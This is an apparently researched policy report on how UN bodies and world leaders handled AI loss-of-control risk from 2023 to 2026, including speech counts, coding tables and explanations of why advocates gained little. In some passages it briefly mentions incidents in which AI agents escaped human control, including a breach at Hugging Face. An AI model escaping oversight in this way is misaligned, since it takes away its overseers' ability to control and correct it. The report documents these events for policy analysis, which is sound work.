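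The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block a text there as easily as at the UN. Britain may have a better chance of winning agreement on standards than the September signatories have of winning agreement on an institution, because Kratsios objected most clearly to new governance structures. Standards that each country applies itself would avoid that objection but leave the United States and China to judge their own companies.

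Britain could apply the guardrails at home without waiting for either, for example by passing a law that requires independent tests of models from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. Until then, Burnham can only ask companies to cooperate with the institute's tests.

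## How often world leaders spoke of AI catastrophe in the General Assembly

Burnham was one of many leaders who spoke about AI in the general debate of September 2026. When the debate closed, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised the subject, compared with five in 2022. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) gives the number of speakers as 194, so about two-thirds mentioned AI. More speakers mentioned AI than climate change or human rights.

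Rahman counted speeches about AI of any kind, so the figure does not measure how many leaders feared losing control of it. A president who wanted cheaper access to the technology counted the same as one who feared extinction. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) made the figure easier to misread by describing AI as "artificial general intelligence".

### Who counted the speeches

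The earliest figures are for 2017. AP's *AI is on the world's mind* counted three speakers who raised AI that year, while *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an academic paper, gives two. Guterres told the Assembly in 2023 that only two other leaders mentioned AI when he did in 2017, so both figures can be right, depending on whether one counts the Secretary-General.

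For 2023, AP had counted more than 20 speakers when it published its story. Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) found AI in 39 speeches over the whole debate. It also found digital development in 44 speeches, cybersecurity in 23, content policy in seven, human rights in six and economic questions in four. An AI system drafted this analysis and experts refined it, according to Digital Watch's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)*. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also gives about 39 speeches, but its source is Digital Watch.

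| Debate | Who counted | Speakers or speeches mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AP | 3 |
| 2022 | President of the General Assembly | 5 |
| 2023 | AP, in a story from that September | More than 20 |
| 2023 | Digital Watch | 39 |
| 2026 | President of the General Assembly | 128 |

None of these figures comes with a list of search terms. One count may include every speech that contains "AI", while another may include only speeches with at least a sentence on the subject. Digital Watch's *Predictions ahead of UNGA 78* (2023) does name the words it counted, reporting 125 mentions of "digital" and 66 of "cyber" in the 2022 speeches. But these are totals of mentions, and one speech can contain several.

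The table has no figures for 2024 or 2025 because we found none. An increase in the number of speakers can't explain much of the later rise, since 189 of the 193 member states already spoke in 2025, according to the United Nations.

The UN General Debate Corpus is a better tool for researchers than press counts. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017) introduced the corpus, which collects the official English text of each country's yearly speech and originally covered 1970 to 2014. The corpus website, *UN Speeches*, now goes back to 1946, and anyone can search it by country, topic, word or year.

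*Mining United Nations General Assembly Debates* (2024) added the speeches of 2023 and applied topic modelling to the corpus, which groups texts with similar meanings and labels each group with its most characteristic words. This method works well for large themes such as climate change, but it would probably miss loss of control over AI, which seldom takes up more than a few sentences. Digital Watch calculated that digital subjects made up 2.51% of the text of the 2023 speeches. The average speech in the original corpus has 123 sentences, so AI, cybersecurity, internet access and all other digital subjects together took up roughly three sentences per speech.

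### What a count of catastrophe would include

Measuring how often leaders spoke of AI catastrophe takes three counts, each narrower than the last:

- the mention count covers speeches that refer to AI at all;
- the danger count covers speeches that name any harm from AI, such as fraud, job losses or autonomous weapons;
- the control count covers speeches in which the speaker warns that people could lose control of AI or that AI itself could cause a catastrophe, or insists that people must stay in charge of AI in general.

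Every figure in the table above is a mention count. No published danger count or control count turned up for any year.

The danger count already requires some judgement. Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh, said in 2026 that today's digital divide must not become an AI divide. That is a worry about his country having too little AI, not about what AI might do. The danger count will probably come close to the mention count if the counter treats unequal access as a danger, and could be much smaller otherwise.

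The control count is even harder, as five speeches from 22 and 23 September 2026 show. The coding is based on the passages that news agencies quoted.

| Speaker | Names a danger | Belongs in the control count | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Stubb, Finland | Yes | Yes | Wants people in charge of AI in general |
| Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine | Yes | No | Speaks about weapons |
| Donald Trump, United States | Barely | No | Mentions catastrophe to dismiss it |
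| Emmanuel Macron, France | Yes | No | Speaks about children and dependence on a few companies |
| António Guterres, UN | Yes | Not counted | Does not represent a member state |

*Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that Stubb called AI the most consequential technology in history and said it would affect "the very essence of our humanity". He then said, "Humans can and should be in the driver's seat." The speech belongs in the control count because he was not talking about a particular weapon or criminal. It is a mild case because he did not describe, in the quoted passage, how people might lose control, and a count limited to explicit warnings would exclude it.

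Zelenskyy spoke of "a real possibility that AI, not only people" would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and said Ukraine needed peace before then. This concerns weapons rather than loss of control, because an army would have let the AI decide. AsiaOne quoted Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information technology, on a Russian drone that seemed to have chosen its own target in August and killed three Ukrainians. If the Russian army had sent the drone to do that, this case also concerns weapons.

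Trump said that critics were claiming "AI is going to kill us all" and that robots would attack. He meant that the warnings were foolish, but a keyword search for "AI" near "kill" would count him among the most alarmed leaders of the week. He added that the same people had said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. Borenstein noted that the 2018 UN report Trump was referring to did not predict this. It estimated that warming might pass 1.5 degrees Celsius in 12 years. The comparison is also weak because the AI warnings came largely from AI researchers and company heads, who had not written the climate report.

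Trump's speech would also produce misleading results in a search for "superintelligence", because he announced that AI would from now on be called "super intelligence" and used the term for AI of every kind. Leaders who spoke after him kept to "artificial intelligence". The only reason to consider him for the danger count is that he conceded that every major technology "brings challenges".

Macron asked governments to act before the consequences of AI came "raining down", and to protect children and young people. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he also wanted each region to have its own computing power and language models, and the ability to audit the systems it uses. He acknowledged a global race to build frontier models and said France intended to take part in it. None of these remarks concerned losing control of AI,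 although his foreign minister chaired the Security Council's meeting on that subject the next day.

Guterres used his farewell address to warn against "killer robots", which would be a remark about weapons even if he spoke for a country.

A count of general debate speeches should exclude remarks made elsewhere at the UN. For example, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Pakistan's foreign minister as saying that slowing down frontier AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", but he said it in the Security Council.

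### The speeches found, 2023 to 2026

The table applies the same rule to four years of speeches. The first two columns of countries would go into the control count.

| Year | Warned of losing control | Insisted that people stay in charge | Too vague to decide | Raised the idea to dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Israel, United Kingdom | United States | Italy, Monaco, Singapore, Somalia | Malta |
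| 2024 | None found | None found | Chile, United States | None found |
| 2025 | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| 2026 | None found | Finland | None found | United States |

These lists are incomplete, so they do not give a total for any year. The evidence is best for 2023 because *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection posted on the forum LessWrong, reproduces passages from at least 24 delegations. For the other years, we have mostly summaries and press quotations, so "None found" may mean only that nobody reported a relevant remark.

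Besides Dowden's, the clearest warning came from Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2023. After listing threats to democracy, jobs and peace, he said a greater danger was that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans, instead of the other way around". He called on the leading nations to address these dangers quickly and together, despite their competition. But he proposed no mechanism and made no specific request of the UN, and he spoke at greater length about longer lives, clean energy and the end of traffic jams.

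President Biden said in 2023 that the United States was working to "make sure we govern this technology — not the other way around". This is about as strong as Stubb's remark three years later, so a count that includes one should include the other, though Biden may have meant little more than good regulation. His 2024 general debate speech was vaguer. He warned of AI's "profound risks" and said there might be no greater test of leadership, but the main example in the account by the website Just Security is disinformation.

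Monaco's Prince Albert listed AI among "existential threats" in 2023, then spoke about cyberattacks and machines that make life-and-death decisions in war. Singapore's foreign minister quoted Guterres's fear of "more danger than we can control" and applied it mainly to weapons. He also correctly predicted that AI agents that negotiate and transact with each other would come next. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, said AI was advancing faster than people could manage its effects, but her example was unemployment. Somalia's prime minister mentioned only "new and terrifying threats".

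Malta's speech shows that the problem with keywords predates Trump. Its speaker said it could seem as if "society has lost control", and within a few sentences blamed "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over". Malta nevertheless wanted more international cooperation on AI.

The word "existential" is no more reliable. Just Security put part of its 2024 report under the heading of existential threats, but the strongest statement there came from Guterres, whom this count excludes. President Gabriel Boric of Chile reminded the Assembly of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm humanity, which could refer to almost any danger. Greece's prime minister feared that people would use AI as a "weapon of control" over others.

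### What most leaders talked about

Most leaders who raised AI were concerned with harms that had already happened or with what their countries lacked. In 2023, Boric told the Assembly about a mother who had gone to the police that day because boys at school had used AI to make pornographic images of her daughter. Barbados worried about fake news, and Indonesia asked for access to safe digital technology. In 2024, Peru, Greece and the United States warned about disinformation and elections, while Brazil and Malawi objected that AI was giving a few countries and companies an unfair advantage.

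The same subjects came up again in 2025. Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA80* summed up the opening day as a demand that technology remain humanity's servant, not its master. A speech that made this demand might well belong in the control count, but the summary combines statements from several delegations, and the other concerns it lists are cybercrime, disinformation and critical minerals. Digital Watch reported that on the last day Nepal called for faster technology transfer to the least developed countries.

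By 2026 there were enough published quotations to compare regions, at least roughly.

| Region | What leaders stressed about AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Africa | Access and skills (DR Congo), a part in writing the rules (South Africa), uses in health, schools and farming (Nigeria) |
| Asia | Technology transfer (Bangladesh), each country's own models (India), shared benefits (South Korea), existing international principles (Japan) |
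| Latin America and the Caribbean | Regulation of large technology firms (Brazil), no regulation in advance (Argentina), a say for every state (Barbados) |
| Europe and Türkiye | Human control (Finland), audits and children (France), AI in war (Ukraine), a UN convention (Türkiye) |
| North America | Faster progress and no global control (United States) |

Unlike the others, African leaders could use their countries' minerals as a bargaining point. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, and South Africa tied its demand for influence to its mineral wealth. Nigeria's vice-president was the most impatient with talk of danger. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he said, though he accepted that AI could be used to wage war.

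Latin American leaders were the most divided. President Lula of Brazil said a handful of companies were running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, along with tax incentives. On the same day, Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for compulsory liability insurance.

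The Asian leaders in the table mostly talked about who would benefit from AI. South Korea had twice brought either the risk of losing control of AI or the leading advocate of concern about it before the Security Council, but it used its general debate speech to propose a global AI hub and warn about inequality.

The European speeches contain most of the talk of safeguards, but this may partly reflect how the sources chose their quotations. News agencies concentrate on famous leaders, and Jahangir and Hendrix picked ten general debate speeches from countries other than the Western AI powers and China. *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) reports that Spain and Brazil urged restraint over the speed of development, but does not quote enough to show what the two countries feared.

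Several governments wanted strong international institutions without giving loss of control as the reason. Spain offered in 2023 to host a future international AI agency, and the Holy See, which speaks as an observer, supported an international organisation for AI. President Erdoğan of Türkiye called in 2026 for a UN convention, which he said was "long overdue". Those who want such an institution because of loss of control therefore have more potential partners than a count of speeches that mention loss of control would suggest.

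### Whether 2026 was a break

Attention to AI did rise. Digital Watch and Rahman probably counted differently, but that can't explain the whole difference between 39 speeches and 128. Even if Digital Watch had missed half of the speeches on AI in 2023, the true number would have been 78, still well below 128.

Mentions of AI first jumped in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In 2022, 91 countries and the European Union talked about digital subjects, but according to Rahman only five delegations raised AI. In 2023, the number of speakers on digital subjects barely changed, at 94, but 39 speeches included AI. Many leaders had apparently moved from other digital subjects to AI. By 2026, more delegations raised AI than had raised digital subjects of any kind in 2023.

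In 2026 more delegations spoke about AI than about climate. Three years earlier, a UN team analysed the speeches of 178 leaders and ministers and found that their top concerns were climate, development and peace, according to UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Assembly that year that few people were concentrating on AI because the climate crisis was "taking out all of the oxygen".

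There is much less evidence that more leaders warned of losing control. Among the speeches found, three states qualify for the control count in 2023 and one in 2026. The 2023 passages are available at much greater length, so this difference doesn't show that concern fell. UN News reported that questions of "control" were prominent in 2026, but the word can refer to who holds power over AI or to whether anyone can stop it. Rahman used it in the first sense when he warned of a handful of countries and companies controlling the technology.

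Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributed AI's prominence that year to incidents in which systems had escaped human control and to warnings from company insiders, so other speeches besides Stubb's probably touched on the danger. Aguirre also thought so, and headlined his statement with world leaders calling "to rein in superintelligence race", but he published it after two of the six days of speeches.

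The general debate is also an imperfect measure of what governments think. South Africa signed the leaders' call for human control of AI three days before its foreign minister spoke, and Türkiye signed it the day before Erdoğan spoke. The passages Jahangir and Hendrix quote from the two speeches are about Africa's role and a legal framework. A government can take loss of control seriously and still use its annual speech for something its public cares about more.

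Anyone could now make the missing count for 2026 using UNGA81's *Speeches* (2026), a website for searching the UN's automatic transcripts of every statement in the debate. The transcripts contain errors, so whoever does the count would have to check important passages against the official record. Ideally, two people would code each AI passage separately and publish the sentences on which they disagreed. They would have to do the same for 2023, because a 2026 count alone could not show whether the fear had spread.

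## Why the advocates won so little ground

A leader risks little by warning about AI in a speech, so comparing what the advocates asked for with what they got is a better measure of their success. The table does this for the ten cases. It lists as allies only those who publicly supported a request or something close to it.

| Who asked, and when | Request | Asked of | Allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
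| Yi Zeng and Mozambique, July 2023 | A working group on AI (Zeng); a treaty if credible evidence emerged (Mozambique) | Security Council; all states | None on record | Neither |
| United Kingdom, 2023–2024 | Guardrails and testing | Governments and companies, mostly outside the UN | 27 other governments and the European Union at its summit | Summits and a testing institute, but no UN commitment |
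| Safety organisations, 2023 | Safety research, audits, an expert panel | UN and member states, through the Compact | Guterres, on research | The panel and compatible standards, but no research programme |
| Apollo Research and others, 2024 | An observatory, incident tracking, recognition of existential risk | Advisory Body | Association for Progressive Communications, on halting risky development | A proposal for voluntary incident sharing, which the Assembly left out |
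| AGI experts and red-lines campaigners, 2025 | A special session; agreed limits by the end of 2026 | General Assembly; governments | Former Assembly presidents; more than 200 public figures | Neither by early December 2026 |
| Centre for Future Generations, IHRB and others, 2026 | Independent tests and disclosure by companies | Global Dialogue | Brazil, France, Latvia, other rights groups | Nothing in the co-chairs' four main conclusions |
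| Scientific Panel, 2026 | None, because it may only inform | All member states | Guterres | A UN expert finding that nobody has solved the control of AI agents |
| Finland and Norway, September 2026 | Testing before release, incident reports, a possible institution | Companies and UN members | 18 other countries at publication, 19 by a count the next day, and the European Commission | A declaration in Paris with six countries, but no UN study so far |
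| Bengio and company heads, September 2026 | Incident reporting and common tests; licences (Bengio) | Security Council | France, Britain | No agreed text reported |
| Leaders in the general debate, 2023–2026 | Mostly warnings, with few requests | Other leaders | No organised group | More speeches about AI, but no decision |

### Whether "little ground" is fair

The advocates won little ground in what governments promised. Neither the Compact nor resolution 79/325 commits governments to prevent loss of control, fund alignment research or report incidents. The advocates also did not obtain a treaty or a special session.

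The Scientific Panel is the main exception. The Future of Life Institute asked for a panel of experts in March 2023, and the Assembly created one 29 months later. The institute deserves little of the credit, because Brazil and the Advisory Body also wanted one. Leila Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Panel the direct product of the Advisory Body's recommendation.

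Governments also did not create the Panel to study loss of control. The first draft of the Panel's mandate, reproduced by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), asked for assessments of AI's "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts". The only specific subjects that clause listed were gaps in countries' capacity and bias in models. The Panel's members chose to write about loss of control after an incident that no negotiator could have foreseen.

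Analysts disagreed about the Panel's value from the start. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) called the resolution a "timely and substantive step" at a time when consensus was rare. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) expected the Panel and the Dialogue to be "mostly powerless", though able to influence the global agenda. It asked whether such bodies could raise the alarm about a looming AI catastrophe and arrange the cooperation needed to prevent it. Within a year the Panel had raised the alarm, but governments had not agreed on how to cooperate.

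The advocates gained an official source of advice that took their concern seriously, which they had lacked in 2023, but they secured hardly any obligations. A good explanation has to account for both outcomes.

### Development and access came first

Most UN members are developing countries, and many of them want more AI before they want limits on it. If their priorities decided the outcome, texts that all 193 members had to accept should have included little on loss of control and more on money and training. The Compact fits this pattern, since its final text left out Guterres's proposed fund for research on existential risks but kept support for AI skills.

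Governments made these priorities clear in February 2024, before the Compact was drafted. According to Digital Watch's machine-generated summaries, Botswana asked on behalf of the African Group for finance, technology transfer and training, and Brazil wanted development at the core of the Compact. Later that month Bangladesh asked for the preamble to recognise the digital divide, and for a principle of digital sovereignty. Brazil also spoke for a group of Portuguese-speaking countries that includes Mozambique. In July 2023 Mozambique had warned the Security Council that people might no longer be able to control AI safely, but according to Digital Watch's summary, the group's statement was about local languages and content.

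The G77 took the same approach to resolution 79/325. In January, its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) began with the digital divide and asked for states' priorities to be central to the outcomes of the Dialogue. In February the G77 suggested five subjects for the Scientific Panel under opportunities, including AI for the development goals, and one under risks, "Potential risks of emerging systems". Loss of control could come under that heading, but a bloc worried about it would probably have named it. In March the G77 added that both new bodies should stay focused on sustainable development.

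The hardest argument was about who would choose the Panel's experts. The G77 wanted government representatives to form the plenary and member states to elect its leaders, and it strongly rejected a selection committee. Tech Policy Press quotes Iran as saying that the choice "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". Many Western governments preferred an independent, merit-based process, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS.

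Negotiations over appointments and capacity-building left little time to discuss any particular danger from AI. The co-facilitators proposed an independent appointment committee in one draft, then gave states more control in the next. In June 2025 Global Partners Digital reported that the G77 and China still could not support the text and wanted more help for developing countries with AI policies and laws. The bloc joined the consensus in August, after eight months of talks. The G77 warned other delegations that its flexibility did not mean it would compromise on its core priorities, "first and foremost" capacity-building.

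The G77 kept the same position in 2026. In April it asked the Dialogue's co-chairs for more on financing, the environment, jobs and the effect of sanctions on access to AI, and in Geneva in July it called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It read the Scientific Panel's report as confirming what developing countries had been saying about the concentration of computing power, data and expertise. Part of the report supports that reading, but the G77 did not mention the Panel's findings on loss of control.

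Developing countries' priorities do not amount to opposition. In March 2025 the G77 wanted the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks, which is more than the Assembly adopted. A stronger Dialogue would have helped anyone hoping for limits on frontier AI. Rich countries did not press frontier AI risk in the Compact talks either. Australia, speaking also for Canada and New Zealand, asked for human rights, digital inclusion and the safety of children online. In the statements considered here, no developing country turned down a proposal on loss of control, but hardly anyone had made one.

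Consensus also helps the G77 less than the explanation suggests. Its 134 members could win any vote in the Assembly if they stayed united, so they need consensus less than any other group. The practice mainly protects governments that would lose a vote, such as the United States.

Developing countries have a good answer to the complaint that they put access first. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the main AI governance initiatives, and only seven, all developed, belonged to every one. In Geneva, the G77 accepted that human oversight and safeguards are essential, but said countries need "concrete support" to put them into practice. A ministry without AI experts can do little with a frontier model's test results. The leaders who signed the September call seem to have understood this, since they asked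 for access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region.

### The United States and China refused outside control

If the refusal of the two leading AI powers was decisive, governments should have accepted advice but rejected inspections, licences and binding limits. This explanation fits the ten cases better than the others do. The General Assembly created a panel to inform governments, but no UN body gained authority over an AI developer.

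The American refusal is explicit. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation". CSIS links the American position to competition with China. President Trump's AI Action Plan had criticized international bodies for promoting "burdensome regulations" and being open to Chinese influence, and his administration wanted other countries to adopt American technology and standards instead. In February 2026 the United States opposed the appointment of the Scientific Panel's members, which its delegate called "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reported. That September Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to a Xinhua report in the Global Times.

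China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). CSIS thinks China sees UN governance as a way to weaken American leadership and win goodwill among developing countries. But Chatham House reports that in the Compact negotiations China worked with the G77 to promote strict sovereignty and non-interference. Those principles would be hard to reconcile with foreign inspections of Chinese laboratories.

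China also manages the risk through its own rules. Zhang (2026) noted in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that Chinese authorities published a third version of their AI safety framework nine days before the Council met in September 2026. Zhang cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek and Moonshot would brief the Council, but 尚 and 谭 name only Bengio and the three American company heads as invited speakers. The explanation is therefore well supported for the United States. We can say that China wants the UN to write rules but has not offered to let outsiders enforce them.

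American opposition doesn't fit the timing so well. Before 2025 the United States was much friendlier to international work on AI. CSIS lists the Bletchley Declaration, the first General Assembly resolution on AI and a Council of Europe treaty among the steps President Biden's government supported. Yet the request for safety research failed in those years, and the Compact included nothing about preventing loss of control. The United States did oppose new institutions in the Compact talks, but adding a sentence about the risk would not have created one.

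American opposition also has limits in the Assembly, where it could not stop the UN from setting up the Panel, an advisory body. The United Nations recorded 117 votes for appointing the Panel and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

Those who want to go ahead without the great powers argue that rules can matter even if nobody enforces them. Chatham House thought the new UN bodies could produce non-binding norms that "can still be powerful". CSIS was more doubtful, because meaningful global governance is hard without the country that leads the technology. Whether states can go ahead without the great powers depends on what they want to do. Twenty countries could agree on a form for reporting incidents and hope that others adopt it, but they couldn't send inspectors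 to San Francisco without US consent.

The United States and China may both be willing to accept some kind of check. In September 2024 The Irish Times quoted Thorsten Jelinek, a governance expert who works in Berlin and Beijing, on the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the two sides would keep their models secret but tell each other what the models could do, so that neither would be taken by surprise. Their narrow 2026 deal on AI incidents is a step in that direction, and it suggests that the two governments object less to exchanging information than to outside supervision.

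### Britain took the issue to its own summits

The United Kingdom knew more about frontier AI than most governments and had a seat in every UN negotiation, but it did its practical work on the subject outside the UN. If that was the main obstacle, frontier AI risk should have made more progress at the UN whenever another state raised it there.

The efforts of South Korea, Finland and Norway suggest that a committed state can bring allies and attention, but that these are not always enough. South Korea's delegate raised loss of control in the Security Council in December 2024, and in September 2025 the country used its Council presidency to hold a debate with Bengio as a briefer. Its president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the debate and said it was time "to explore new governance structures", the Stimson Center reported, but the Council adopted no text. Finland and Norway did better in 2026, when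 they won over leaders from several continents in about a week, but they too have yet to obtain a UN decision.

Britain's choice probably mattered most in the Compact negotiations, where it could have proposed wording, which the safety organisations had no power to do. It might not have persuaded the other governments, but none of them proposed wording in Britain's place.

Critics add that the summits made agreement at the UN harder. In a May 2026 South Centre brief, *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, Narayanan and Danish argue that the growing number of high-level AI events has produced a governance system that marginalises many developing countries' priorities. They were writing about these events in general, not only Britain's. Still, a government that had no part in a summit has little reason to adopt its conclusions.

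Defenders of the summits can reply that these meetings led to the International AI Safety Report, which the Scientific Panel later used. Chatham House asked countries active in several forums, including Britain, to help connect those forums. On the evidence, the summits did more to provide the UN with knowledge than with a government willing to act on it.

### The charge that talk of extinction is a distraction

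Many scholars and human rights groups told the UN that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already causes. They outnumbered the safety organisations, so they may have persuaded officials to avoid the subject. The best example is the Advisory Body, which received strong objections of this kind from AlgorithmWatch and Joanna Bryson in 2024 and concentrated on near-term risks in its final report. But the experts it surveyed had also emphasised near-term risks, so we can't tell how much the objections contributed.

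In the last months of the Compact negotiations, governments did the drafting without the critics. Loss of control still did not return to the text, as it might have if the critics had been the main obstacle.

The rights groups also lost much of what they wanted for themselves. In June 2025 Global Partners Digital complained that the latest draft of resolution 79/325 reduced stakeholders' part in the Dialogue to a single plenary segment and contained no clear links to the UN's human rights bodies. It also objected that the draft covered only non-military AI, since armed forces and civilians can use many of the same systems. The drafters kept this limit and made it explicit in late June, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Since these groups could not protect their own place in the process, they probably lacked the power to keep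 another subject out of it.

Competition from other demands is a more plausible explanation than a failure to persuade. In an article on the Compact, Bot Populi, a website on digital justice, listed demands it considered non-negotiable: public money for digital infrastructure in poorer countries, freedom for states to set their own rules on data flows, and commitments on labour and environmental rights. A government could accept all of these and still worry about losing control of AI, but delegations have limited time and give priority to demands backed by many organisations and governments.

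The most influential dismissal of existential risk came from the American government, which few of these critics would regard as an ally. Kratsios grouped existential risk with social equity and climate "catastrophism", causes that many rights groups support. The American government therefore did not need these critics to persuade it to dismiss the risk.

Some advocates have answered the charge by widening their case. In 2023 the Simon Institute argued that bias and loss of control have common causes, so the same measures would help with both. According to Xinhua, Bengio warned the Security Council in 2026 of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. The rights groups also worry about concentration of power, and both sides already want incident reporting and independent audits. They can still cooperate, though their disagreement about extinction has made it less pleasant.

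### Evidence that looked speculative

Until 2026 the advocates relied mostly on laboratory results, forecasts and the opinions of well-known scientists. Russia told the Security Council in 2023 that scientists should first establish what the risks were. Yann LeCun said in 2024 that there was no evidence of an existential risk from current AI. If governments held back because the evidence was weak, a real incident should have changed their behaviour.

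The advocates did gain some ground after the breach at Hugging Face. Within about two months, the Scientific Panel had published a brief on it, 22 political leaders had asked for firmer control and the Security Council had held its first meeting on the subject. In 2023 Guterres had told the Council that AI's creators were warning of existential risk. Three years later he gave that warning himself, naming runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He also called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risk, backed by independent oversight.

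The evidence changed at the same time as company heads began issuing alarming warnings about their own products. Jonas Gahr Støre gave those warnings as a reason for his initiative, while the leaders' call mentions the incidents involving AI agents. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the new support came from the incidents and how much from the warnings by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

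Evidence had less effect on the governments with the strongest objections. In 2025 Kratsios dismissed existential risk as an ideology. In 2026 he argued that worries about control did not justify a pause or a new global structure. He had reached the same conclusion by different reasoning, which suggests that lack of evidence was never the main reason for his position. Russia accepted the aim of human control but wanted each state to decide on its own measures.

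This explanation also fits the Security Council better than the negotiations. The G77 hardly discussed the danger in its statements on resolution 79/325, and did not call it unproven. Its delegates may not have considered the risk enough to doubt it.

Advocates object to the demand for proof. The researchers at Oxford and New York appealed to the precautionary principle in 2024, and the Scientific Panel later wrote of an "evidence dilemma". They are right that waiting has risks. But Mozambique's proposal for a treaty required credible evidence of an existential risk, and even the 2026 incident would not clearly have met that condition. The Panel found no reliable estimate of how likely extinction is.

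### Few advocates, and requests the UN could not grant

The last explanation concerns the advocates. They were few, accounting for four or five of the 178 Compact papers, and some had worked together or shared funding. Most of the organisations were based in rich countries. The group of nine AGI experts was a partial exception, with members from Brazil, China and Costa Rica.

The advocates also asked for some things that the UN had no power to give. If this was their main mistake, we would expect their more modest requests to have succeeded. The table separates requests that the General Assembly could have met with a resolution from those that needed a treaty or national laws.

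| Request | Could the Assembly grant it? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Yes | The Assembly created it in 2025 |
| Voluntary sharing of AI incidents | Yes, as an invitation to states | Absent from resolution 79/325 |
| Fund for research on existential risks | Yes, with voluntary contributions | Absent from the Compact |
| Special session on AGI | Yes, if a majority of states asked for one | No government requested it |
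| Study of an international AI agency | Yes | Not started |
| Licences for frontier developers | No, national laws or a treaty | No UN agreement |
| Red lines with enforcement | No, probably a treaty | No agreement |
| Inspection of laboratories | No, the host state's consent | No agreement |

Only one of the five requests within the Assembly's power succeeded, so asking for too much can't be the whole problem. The successful request, for an expert panel, had supporters who wanted it for different reasons. Brazil hoped for advice on AI's social and economic effects, the G77 wanted to learn how to benefit from AI, and Guterres had long wanted a global scientific body. The other four requests mattered mainly to people already worried about frontier AI.

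The panel also had help from inside the UN. In 2024 the development news organisation Devex reported that a draft summary of the Advisory Body's final report was circulating as the Compact negotiations neared their end. An observer told Devex that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had released it to key players to influence the talks. A safety organisation limited to 300 words on a form had no comparable way to reach negotiators at the right moment.

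Another difficulty is that poorer countries may see proposals from rich ones as a restriction. After Argentina dissociated itself from the Compact, CEPA, an American think tank, observed that developing countries resist global frameworks they think encroach on their autonomy. Argentina is an odd example because its government objects to regulation by anyone, but Pakistan's complaint about "gatekeeping" in 2026 shows that the concern is real.

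The advocates could reply that small numbers are normal at the start of a campaign, and that large requests can make smaller ones look reasonable. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second has less support. The leaders' call of 2026 promised only to "explore" an institution, and it appears to have resulted more from that summer's incidents and the company heads' warnings than from earlier demands for a treaty.

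Finland and Norway's success also shows that the office advocates hold matters more than how many of them there are. A president and a prime minister found more government support in a week of phone calls than the safety organisations had in three years of writing papers, although the agents' behaviour had made those conversations much easier.

### What 2026 tested

By September 2026 the advocates had better evidence and a coalition of governments, while the great powers' main objections were unchanged, so the year is a partial test of the explanations. If the advocates had lacked only evidence and allies, the UN could be expected to move towards common rules. If the great powers were the main obstacle, governments could be expected to talk more and cooperate in smaller groups, but not to give any UN body authority.

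So far the second description is closer. There were speeches and a briefing at the UN, but the new commitments came from outside it. For example, *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and companies in Paris promised to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents.

The result is provisional because less than three months have passed since the leaders' call. The Assembly needed eight months to negotiate resolution 79/325, and the Compact took far longer. The coalition will have its first opportunities to put a request into a negotiated text at the second Global Dialogue and the review of the Compact.

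A vote in late November gave some idea of what to expect there. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, considered a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft would confirm that the UN has a role in convening talks on civilian AI for development, and it addressed support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly had agreed on these subjects without a vote in 2025, but this time 79 countries voted for the text and 57 against. EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports 42.

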